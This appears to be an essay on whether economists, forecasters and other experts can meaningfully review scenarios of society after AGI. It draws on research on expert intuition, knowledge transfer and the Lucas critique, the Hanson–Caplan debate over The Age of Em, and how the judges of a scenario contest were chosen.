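# Who can judge scenarios of the world after AGI? Expert review where no one has direct expertise

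## What a reviewer of a post-AGI scenario is asked to judge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A post-AGI scenario is a detailed description of a society after such AI exists, with or without an account of how it got there. Research institutes, AI companies and contest entrants write these scenarios, and contest judges, invited commentators and survey respondents review them. Many reviewers are economists, historians, security analysts or machine-learning researchers, and some are generalists with a good forecasting record. Neither they nor anyone else has lived in a society like the ones they assess. Reviewers are asked to judge several different things, and the value of their verdicts depends partly on which.

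### AGI and the world after it

The definition above is one of many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the literature contains dozens of related definitions, which apply to different systems. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and RAND researchers checked. They also list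 stricter definitions, including one that requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually everything.

The threshold for AGI matters more now because some people think AI has reached it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and to the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's machines do. By Agüera y Arcas's dating, the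 world has been post-AGI for years and is still much as it was before.

Post-AGI scenarios are mostly about how society changes, and this, rather than the mere existence of AGI, makes them hard to judge. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capable system exists somewhere, people put it to wide use, and society measurably changes. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

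Post-AGI scenarios tend to describe a world that has changed a lot. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their scenario includes much longer healthy lives and material abundance for everyone, but also new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies kept in power by AI, competition for resources in space, and disputes over the rights of digital beings. Superintelligent advisers might help governments keep up, but human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions.

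Genewein and colleagues doubt that there would be one big step. They think a series of upheavals may be more likely as AI moves from AGI to artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually every task. They also allow that AGI might change life only about as much as the internet or the smartphone did. The writer of a scenario has to pick one of these futures, and the reviewer has to judge both that choice and the scenario's details at once, often without being told which matters more.

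### Plausible, consistent, probable

In a hypothetical scenario set in 2050, world output grows 20% a year, most people live on dividends, and AI systems advise governments. A reviewer is asked whether this is a good scenario.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies heavily on scenarios in its reports. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible account of how things may develop, based on coherent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. By this standard, a good scenario is plausible and internally consistent. The definition doesn't include probability, though people who commission reviews of AI scenarios often want that judged too.

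A scenario is plausible if it could happen given what is known, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) considers a scenario plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", and distinguishes plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. The last distinction is useful because a reviewer who would hate to live on dividends may be tempted to judge a scenario where people do so implausible.

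Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) review the research in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* and conclude that people judge plausibility by fit with past experience and present knowledge. That is sensible for most scenarios, but it nearly decides the verdict in advance for one in which output grows 20% a year. At that rate output doubles every 3.8 years, compared with about 23 years at the roughly 3% the world is used to. A reviewer who judges plausibility by fit with the past will reject the scenario on its growth rate alone. Another may judge plausibility by asking only whether a known mechanism could produce such growth, and accept the scenario because machines that build and run other machines could multiply faster than workers do.

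"Plausible" can also be read as "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues ran a simulated planning exercise about either the coronavirus or the UK housing market, and asked participants for extreme values that were still "probable", still "plausible", or "surprising". Participants gave similar values for "probable" and "plausible", and more extreme ones only for "surprising". Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, object to treating the two ideas as rival schools that a planner must choose between, and want a wider set of combinations. That seems right, but a reviewer still needs to know which of the two she is being asked to judge.

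Internal consistency is the question of whether the parts of a scenario can all be true together. Here there are real methods. *Polyscene* (2026) describes two, morphological analysis and cross-impact balance analysis, both of which work through the parts of a scenario in pairs. In the second, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) lays it out, analysts break the future into factors, give each factor a few possible states, and score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A scenario $z$ picks one state for every factor. The support for state $l$ of factor $j$ is then the sum of the influences from all the other choices:

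$$S_j(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l)$$

The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has more support than the one it picked.

Suppose the factor is people's main source of income, and its states are wages, dividends and government payments. One reviewer thinks that 20% growth produced by machines scores −2 for wages, +2 for dividends and +1 for government payments, and that AI advice to governments makes no difference. Dividends score highest, as the scenario assumes, so this part of it passes. A second reviewer expects the owners of the machines to keep their shares, and so gives dividends for most people −1 and government payments +2, which makes this part fail. Both reviewers added the scores correctly, but the result is only as good as their causal judgements, which here are about an economy nobody has observed.

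Checking claims in pairs also misses some contradictions. Firms in the scenario might also spend a sum equal to nearly all their profits on new machines (growth that fast needs a lot of investment), pay out nearly all their profits as dividends, and raise no money from outside. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. An economist would spot this without having seen 2050, because it is a matter of bookkeeping, and such contradictions are among the firmest findings a reviewer can report.

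Probability is the most demanding of these judgements, and each uncertain detail added to a scenario lowers it. Suppose a reviewer gives an 80% chance that AGI exists by 2050. If it does, she gives a 15% chance that growth is 20%. Given both, she gives a 25% chance that most people receive dividends, and given all three, a 90% chance that AI systems advise governments. Each number after the first is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes something else has happened. Multiplying the four numbers gives the whole scenario a probability of 2.7%. She can consistently judge the scenario plausible and free of contradictions but very unlikely. If a panel asks only for one overall mark, it can't tell which of these judgements the mark reflects.

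### Who would normally judge each claim

The scenario took one sentence to state, but it contains many claims, and they belong to different people.

| Claim in the 2050 scenario | Who would normally judge it |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all cognitive work | Machine-learning researchers |
| World output grows 20% a year | Economists who study long-run growth |
| Mines, power stations and factories expand fast enough to allow it | Engineers and energy analysts |
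| Wages have become a minor source of income | Labour economists |
| Most people own shares, or a claim on a public fund, large enough to live on | Public-finance economists, political scientists, historians of property and taxation |
| Governments ask AI systems for advice and mostly follow it | Scholars of public administration |
| Rival states have not corrupted the advice | Security analysts |
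| The advice serves the people governed | Machine-learning researchers for part of it; nobody for the rest |
| Voters keep real power although the state no longer needs their work | No discipline |
| Most adults are content to live without jobs | No discipline |
| The advising systems have no interests that deserve protection | No discipline with an agreed test |

Scholars have relevant knowledge, even though no discipline studies the world after AGI directly. Sociologists have studied retired people, heirs and the long-term unemployed, but these groups all live among people who go to work. Political scientists have theories about why rulers share power with people whose taxes and soldiers they need, but rulers in the scenario no longer need either. Philosophers can show that an argument about the interests of machines is bad, though they can't run a test that settles the matter.

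The scenario also claims that everything in the table can be true at once, but the table has no row for that claim. The growth economist may accept 20% if someone assures her that the power stations are possible, and the engineer may accept the power stations if someone assures him that the money is available. Neither examines the other's part, so no one checks whether the parts are consistent with each other.

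The people in the right-hand column are domain experts, with recognised training and work in a field such as economics or machine learning. Organisers also turn to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes them as rare individuals who consistently beat even the pooled predictions of a crowd. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria for the label vary between studies, and that recent work often uses "superforecaster level" for the combined predictions of several professional forecasters rather than those of one person. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate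 forecasters and the general public.

The table has no row for superforecasters, who are practiced at turning scattered evidence into a numerical forecast and revising it when the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers know the field but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters lack knowledge of the field. They add that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's judgment on AGI.

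### What ordinary review has that this lacks

An economist who referees a study of a minimum wage increase, by comparison, has read dozens of such studies. She has seen later data confirm some and contradict others, so she has some idea of which warning signs to take seriously. She and the other referees also roughly agree on what makes a decent comparison group, even when they disagree about the minimum wage. Psychologists link reliable expert intuition to similar conditions, namely a regular environment and the chance to learn from it.

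The reviewer has only a few partly similar cases to compare with the 2050 scenario. A small country that strikes oil can grow by 20% a year for a few years, but the world economy never has. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, but not one large enough to live on. These cases are worth knowing about, but each resembles the scenario in only one respect and happened in an otherwise ordinary world, while the scenario changes the rest of the world too.

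Reviewers of post-AGI scenarios have no feedback on how similar judgements turned out. In forecasting, a forecast resolves when someone can check it against what happened. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% followed by a dry day shows very little. Weather forecasters get a result every day, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts behind it. They also note that good calibration on short, sharply worded questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones.

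Much of the 2050 scenario would be hard to resolve as true or false even in 2050. Even "Output grows 20% a year" would require statisticians to price goods that did not exist the year before. "Most people live on dividends" needs a threshold and a decision about whether payments from a public fund count. "AI systems advise governments" is arguably true already, if it includes an official asking a chatbot a question. The conditional forecasts will never resolve if AGI has not arrived by 2050.

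Reviewers also have few shared standards. Sarma and colleagues think that disputes about AGI look like what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which people have no common view of what counts as evidence or even of which questions to ask. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where competing groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades. The standards that do exist are specific to each discipline. A growth economist and a machine-learning researcher can each recognize good work in their own field, but neither field has rules for weighing a fault in the economics against a fault in the engineering.

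Any panel raises three separate questions: whether the reviewers agree, whether they are right, and whether anyone could tell. Ten economists may all reject growth of 20% because they learned the same models, in which case their agreement is evidence about their training as much as about 2050. If they split evenly, half of them are right about whether it will happen, but no one can tell which half until the date arrives. Even the outcome may not show who was right. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts affect the events they describe by moving money, talent and regulation. If governments read the 2050 scenario, dislike the part about dividends and tax the owners of the machines instead, the scenario will not come true, but the reviewers who called it plausible may still have been right.

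## Whether expertise carries over to a transformed society: theory and laboratory tests

Reviewers of post-AGI scenarios all depend on transfer, which means using knowledge or skill from one setting in another. Psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and economists have studied when transfer works. Their research was mostly about firefighters, physicists or inflation, but much of what they found applies here.

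### Regular environments and good feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of experts, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts with remarkably good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both think that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind what the expert has learned from similar cases. Such intuition requires a regular environment, in which cues have a stable relationship to what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

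Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both good cues and feedback. Some could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders get plenty of feedback, but they have no good cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

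Neither condition holds for most of the 2050 scenario. An economist who has studied a few oil booms can't have learned from them which early signs precede a worldwide boom and which precede a collapse, and nobody will tell her next month whether she was right. The claim that governments mostly follow the advice of AI systems is a little easier to judge, because former civil servants have seen ministers accept and ignore a great deal of advice. Some of the ministers' reasons, such as wanting someone else to blame, may still apply when the adviser is a machine.

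Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasts with stock picking, as tasks where outcomes are close to unpredictable. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can know how. Similar accidents could happen after AGI, in institutions that reviewers know less about.

They also mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. This may be the better comparison for a reviewer with real expertise, because fires are regular enough for the firefighters to have learned from them, but they learned in buildings without this damage.

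Reviewers can't tell from their own confidence whether their judgment is reliable. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on whether the information in front of them is internally consistent, and much less on how good it is. A competent scenario writer removes contradictions, so a polished scenario will tend to make its readers confident whether or not any evidence supports it.

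Expertise also has gaps within a field. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A labour economist who has followed many modest changes in the minimum wage has had some feedback on her predictions about them. She could answer a question about wages in 2050 in the same vocabulary and with the same assurance, but she has had no feedback on predictions like that. Klein observes that engineers and weather forecasters usually decline to answer questions outside their competence. Reviewers can't do this on a panel that requires everyone to score every criterion.

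All this concerns intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind on their own. It gives us reason to distrust a reviewer's immediate sense that a scenario is silly or plausible. It gives us much less reason to distrust a reviewer who adds up the scenario's investment and dividends and finds that firms have spent the same profits twice, since anyone can check her sum.

### Expertise borrowed from another field

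Some reviewers try to fill gaps in their knowledge by learning about other people's fields. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a theory of who can contribute what to technical decisions. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work competently with the people who do it. According to a reviewer in *American Scientist*, the standard example is Collins himself, who studied gravitational-wave physicists until he could discuss their subject like one of them, though he still can't run the experiments or do the mathematics.

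Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, consider an expert who moves to a new field, for instance from high-energy physics to gravitational-wave physics. They call the skills she brings with her technical referred expertise, and they think these are useful only if she gains at least interactional expertise in the new field. Without it, she can solve an equation that colleagues give her, but they have to know what the answer is for.

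An economist who reviews a post-AGI scenario needs to know something about machine learning, which she can learn by talking to researchers who will correct her mistakes. She also needs to know about the society in the scenario, but it has no members to talk to. If Collins and his colleagues are right that this kind of knowledge requires such conversation, she can't acquire it, and neither can the engineer or the historian on the panel.

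Other skills learned in one field can be used in another with less knowledge of the new field. Collins and colleagues describe managers who have learned that scientists often call their own approach simple and ready to use, and insist that rival approaches won't work. An experienced manager can discount such claims in a field she has just joined. A reviewer who has watched several technologies arrive late could similarly discount a scenario's account of how AGI gets built, but that experience would not help her judge whether people in 2050 would be content without jobs.

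Whoever chooses the fields for an expert review can leave out people with relevant expertise. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists treated this as a problem about isotopes, soil and vegetation, and left out the farmers, who knew how sheep farming on those hills worked. Collins and colleagues regard this as a technical mistake, since the farmers had relevant expertise. An organiser who treats dividends in 2050 as a problem in finance can make the same mistake by leaving out the historian of taxation, who knows how often governments have changed the rules on what owners may keep.

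### Choosing between experts

Every reviewer is a layperson about most of a post-AGI scenario. If two engineers disagree about power stations, the growth economist has to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson in her position might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
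- agreement from other experts
- other people's appraisals of the experts, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who sees someone get many such predictions right has good reason to trust that person's next one, even without understanding the astronomy. No such record exists for post-AGI claims, and it is an open question whether an expert's accuracy on nearer questions carries over to questions about 2050.

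Counting heads is easier, and Goldman shows with probability theory why it can mislead. Let $H$ be some claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each endorsing it. Their joint endorsement multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose an economist would endorse a true claim about growth 60% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Her endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second economist who is equally reliable and reaches his view independently doubles them again. But if he learned the same model from the same teachers and would agree with her 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, his endorsement adds no evidence, and neither would endorsements from eight more economists like him.

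David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's examples is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But a panel's organiser can do without the general principle as long as she has a way to find out how many of her reviewers learned the same model.

Experts' interests can also bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Employees of AI companies have an obvious stake in how people see the world after AGI. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for an outsider to spot, because the people she would ask about it have it too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) goes further and argues for giving up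 the search for a general way to pick the right expert.

### When behaviour adapts: the Lucas critique

Economists have their own reason to worry that expertise may not carry over. In the 1970s they used large statistical models to forecast the economy and compare policies. Many models included a Phillips curve, which links higher inflation to lower unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could not support such conclusions, however well they fitted past data.

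His argument starts from the form that the models shared:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. To test a policy, economists kept $\theta$ fixed and changed $x$. But $\theta$ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. If the government changes its rule for making policy, which Lucas writes as $\lambda$, people who understand the new rule change their expectations and then their behaviour. So $\theta$ depends on $\lambda$, written $\theta(\lambda)$, and an estimate made under the old rule can be wrong under the new one.

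Lucas applies this to the Phillips curve. In his model, a firm sees its own price rise before it knows whether all prices are rising. It guesses that some of the rise reflects demand for its own product, so it produces more. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than firms expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output. If firms expect 2% inflation and get 6%, output is 2% above normal. Once they expect 6%, output returns to normal but inflation stays at 6%. An economist with data from the years when firms expected 2% would have found a reliable relation between inflation and output, but a government that used it to raise output would have lost the gain once firms came to expect the higher inflation.

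The error can be large. Lucas compares two investment tax credits. Firms rarely get the first but expect to keep it once they do, while the second comes and goes. With the interest and depreciation rates he uses, introducing the temporary credit stimulates about seven times as much investment as introducing the first, because firms hurry to use it before it ends.

Lucas wrote about economic policy, but his argument covers any change in the conditions that people plan around, including the arrival of AGI. AGI would also change production directly, and Lucas remarks in a footnote that changes in technology can make $\theta$ drift for reasons unrelated to expectations. A small example about wages and jobs shows both effects.

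Suppose firms employ 1,000 people at $40 an hour in jobs that no machine can do. In past data, a 10% wage rise led firms to cut 5% of these jobs. Then AI becomes able to do the same work for the same $40 an hour, but converting a job to AI costs $20,000. No firm converts any jobs while the hourly prices are equal, so the data for the next few years look much like the past data. Now the government raises wages by 10%, to $44. A full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year, so converting it would save $8,000 a year.

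With the same wage rise and technology, employment depends on how long firms expect the law to last. If they expect it to last only a year, converting a job would lose them $12,000, so they keep their workers, apart from the usual 5%, and employment falls to 950. If they expect it to last five years, each conversion costs $20,000 and saves $40,000, so they eventually convert all 1,000 jobs and employment falls to zero. Interest would change the sums a little but not the result.

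The economist can't use her old estimate of 5% to predict which of these will happen, even if it was excellent. But she still knows from her theory what to find out: the price of AI, the cost of converting a job, and how long firms expect the law to last. If a scenario's author has used the old 5%, the economist can call that a mistake without knowing the right number.

Lucas thought the models of his day predicted the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors, but that this success was no evidence about the long-run effects of a new policy. He also thought economists could predict how people would respond to a new rule if the government announced it clearly and past data showed how behaviour varied with such rules. Both conditions would probably fail during the arrival of AGI. Some households might save for a future without wages while others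 assumed their jobs would come back, and past data would include no earlier AGI.

### The best case for transfer: *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most thorough attempt to apply existing social science to a transformed society. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that engineers can scan particular human brains and run them as software. These emulated people, whom he calls ems, think and feel much as humans do, but anyone with the hardware can copy them. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* lists doctoral training in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer, so he could rely less on other people's expertise than most people would have to.

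Much of the book follows from the cost of copying a worker. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20, its owner can make $19 more an hour by adding another copy. Owners keep copying until competition pushes the wage close to $1. This is Thomas Malthus's model, in which population grows until wages barely cover subsistence. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan puts the model at the centre of the book and says it has failed badly for biological humans. Hanson thinks it would work for ems because copying is much faster than raising children. He expects ordinary humans to lose their jobs but live comfortably on their investments, as retirees do now.

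This is a better argument than the general claim that economics must still apply, because Hanson says which theory he uses and what it implies, so a critic can attack a particular step. The investor Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), observes that Hanson takes on questions that scare academics away and gives fairly ordinary answers, mostly from standard though often obscure research. Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, points out that all evidence about human societies comes from the past, but still thinks the book shows what social science can add to thinking about the future.

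Some reviewers doubted the whole method. The physicist Richard Jones rejected nearly everything except the physics, doubting that knowledge of human nature and societies is robust enough to predict a society of ems. He also noted that Hanson often can't make firm predictions. Hanson, in *Age of Em Criticism*, replied that economists regard economics as applying to past and distant societies with different technology, and that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on Jones's general scepticism. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts only physics outside familiar conditions. It is weaker as evidence about ems, because economists can check their ideas about ancient Rome against prices, contracts and coins, but have no way to check whether economics applies to ems.

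Others accepted the method but disputed a step. The economist Peter St Onge did not believe that wages would fall to the tiny cost of running an em, however many workers there were. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson answered that taboos on having children had not prevented very low productivity through most of pre-industrial history. This is a good point about farming societies, but a government might find it easier to control copying in a few large computing centres than births in millions of households.

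A writer in Washington Monthly objected to the assumption that competition finds the most efficient arrangements. The writer agreed that firms come to resemble each other, but argued that imitation and politics explain this at least as well as competition does. The writer preferred to look for forces that limit the range of possible futures instead of predicting one in detail.

The most detailed criticism came from Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* accepts the technology and raises ten objections. The most damaging one for the method is about who gets copied. Hanson reasons that ems will behave like humans because they are copies of humans. But in his scenario only a tiny, carefully chosen group is copied, and Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most docile workaholics they could find. If they did, most of the book's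 details would be wrong. When Hanson asked him to compare the book with what tenured social scientists would have produced, Caplan (2016) put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. He added that standard theory can't be applied at all, because there is no standard theory of which people would be copied.

Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, replied that the docility of ems doesn't matter much for most of the book. Caplan also expected ems to be slaves and told Hanson to read the economics of slavery. Hanson did, and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he found no reason there to think that all ems would be slaves. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found some statements in Hanson's summary of this research wrong and others open to dispute. Borrowed expertise ought to work this way, with someone who knows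 the field correcting the outsider, but nobody can correct Hanson about ems in the same way.

Hanson and Caplan disagreed much more about growth. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, partly because a 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also notes that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. Caplan thinks zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would limit growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. If growth rose from 3% to 6% a year, the economy would take about 12 years to double. The two economists work at the same university and assume the same technology,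 but their doubling times differ by a factor of more than 140.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether the human retirees would keep their property. Hanson argues that ems would depend on the same legal and financial system as humans and would be reluctant to endanger it, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. Caplan points out that ems would think so fast that thousands of years would pass for them in one human year. By his estimate, even a 0.5% chance per generation of ems taking everything would add up to a risk of around 40% per human year. The arithmetic is right for about 100 generations, since $1 - 0.995^{100}$ is 39%. But it assumes that the risk is the same for every generation and independent of what came before, and a legal system that had survived fifty generations might be safer than a new one. Caplan himself expects ems to be docile and not rebel at all.

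No ems exist, so nobody can yet observe who is right in these disagreements. Caplan's 20th percentile is his estimate of how Hanson would rank in a hypothetical competition.

### Which knowledge is likely to survive

Accounting identities are the safest knowledge a reviewer can bring. If wages are 10% of national income in 2050, the other 90% goes to somebody, such as shareholders, landowners or the government. A scenario that leaves all of these recipients poor is wrong in any society that uses the same definitions. But a reviewer can't tell from an accounting identity who gets the money, which is what most of the politics in a post-AGI scenario is about.

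Physical limits also still apply in a transformed society, but they may not constrain growth for a long time. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew 20% a year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 48 years. Growth in the 2050 scenario could therefore continue for decades before this limit ruled it out. In Hanson's economy, energy use that doubled every month would reach that level in just over a year, unless ems found ways to produce more with less energy. A physicist can make this calculation without any opinion about ems, but would need one to estimate how much energy an em economy uses for each unit of output.

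Reasoning about incentives is useful if the reviewer states its assumptions. An employer who can buy the same work for $40 has a reason not to pay $44. This holds after AGI if the work is the same, the employer cares about cost, and no law or custom forbids the change. The argument that copying leads to low wages also depends on assumptions. Most of the reviewers who rejected Hanson's conclusion disputed an assumption, such as free copying or human-like workers, rather than the logic. A reviewer can therefore accept an argument as valid without knowing whether its conclusion will come true.

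Estimated regularities are the least safe to carry over, and much of applied economics consists of them. Examples include the 5% fall in employment and the jump in growth rates from one era to the next, which is based on only two jumps. A third, that workers don't rob pensioners, comes from societies where workers expect to retire themselves. Each might hold in 2050, but a reviewer needs a reason to think that its cause is still operating. In the wage example the cause had stopped operating, and nothing in the data showed this until the law changed.

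### Bridge players under new rules

Psychologists have tested on a small scale what happens to experts when the rules change. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play altered versions of the card game bridge. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, and others affected its deeper rules. A surface change, such as renaming the suits, leaves every good strategy as good as before, whereas a deep change makes some of those strategies bad.

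Bridge suits this purpose because its experts are clearly skilled. Kahneman and Klein count it among the regular environments, since good players reliably find better bets even though luck decides many hands. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* found that expert players had more trouble than novices adapting to a changed bidding procedure. Bridge partners use bids to tell each other about their cards, and experts have spent years learning what each bid implies. These habits mislead them under a new procedure, while novices have few habits to unlearn. But this result is about adapting, and an expert can lose more than a novice from a change and still be the better player afterwards.

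Wiley also describes a study of accountants whose task was closer to what reviewers do. Experts and novices read about a new tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, then had to apply it. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read that most people in 2050 live on dividends may still reason as if they lived on wages, for instance by assuming that a recession would hurt them mainly through unemployment.

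Later work suggests that rigidity doesn't simply increase with knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and they performed about as badly as players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the experts were, the less it affected them. The best players may know so many patterns that one familiar idea doesn't crowd out the rest. An organiser who drops experts from a panel to avoid rigidity could therefore lose the people who are best at noticing when a familiar answer is wrong.

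Research on far transfer, meaning transfer between very different settings, is more discouraging. James Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people how they would improve the Soviet Union's poor agricultural output. Specialists in Soviet politics analysed the causes at length before proposing anything. Chemists, though expert problem-solvers in their own field, answered much as students did. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed training in chess, music and working memory in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) and found that the benefits for other abilities nearly disappeared in well-controlled studies. General cleverness and good habits of thought help somewhat, but excelling in one field doesn't seem to make people much better in distant ones.

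A card game is weak evidence for much beyond this. The bridge players knew the new rules and could see within minutes whether their bids had worked. A reviewer of a post-AGI scenario often has to guess which rules have changed. Many of a society's rules are also unwritten, and people change them as they go, so the rules in 2050 may not stay fixed long enough for anyone to master them.

The novices' advantage doesn't carry over either. Novices at bridge adapted more easily because they had less to unlearn, and after reading the rules they knew as much about the new version as the experts did. No rulebook for 2050 exists, so a layperson on a review panel has fewer misleading habits than an economist but no better source of information. The bridge and accounting studies do support a narrower worry, that specialists may understand a changed assumption and still reason from the old one. An organiser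 could test for this with little effort by asking each reviewer to work out two or three consequences of the main change before scoring the scenario.

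## How contest panels have been composed

Organisers of contests for post-AGI scenarios have to choose judges whether or not anyone is really qualified. Where the judges are known, organisers have mostly chosen their own staff, people who work in communication, and novelists. Academic specialists have taken part more often as entrants or guest lecturers than as judges.

### The world of 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, invited teams to design a plausible and attractive world. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered and 20 became finalists.

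Every entry had to be set in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the world "sector by sector". In this setting, the United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the outlook is good.

Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to 14 questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The questions, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, included how the team's world had avoided an AI arms race, how unequal wealth was, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, and which human rights the United States respected better or worse than in 2022. A security analyst, an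 economist, a demographer and a human-rights lawyer could each have judged one of these answers.

It is unclear whether the panel included anyone like that. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the winners after "an extensive screening, reviewing and judging process" but named no judges. The institute's competition page, launch post and podcast about the contest also omit the judges' names and the scoring method. The launch post referred entrants to a separate site for full details, which may have included both.

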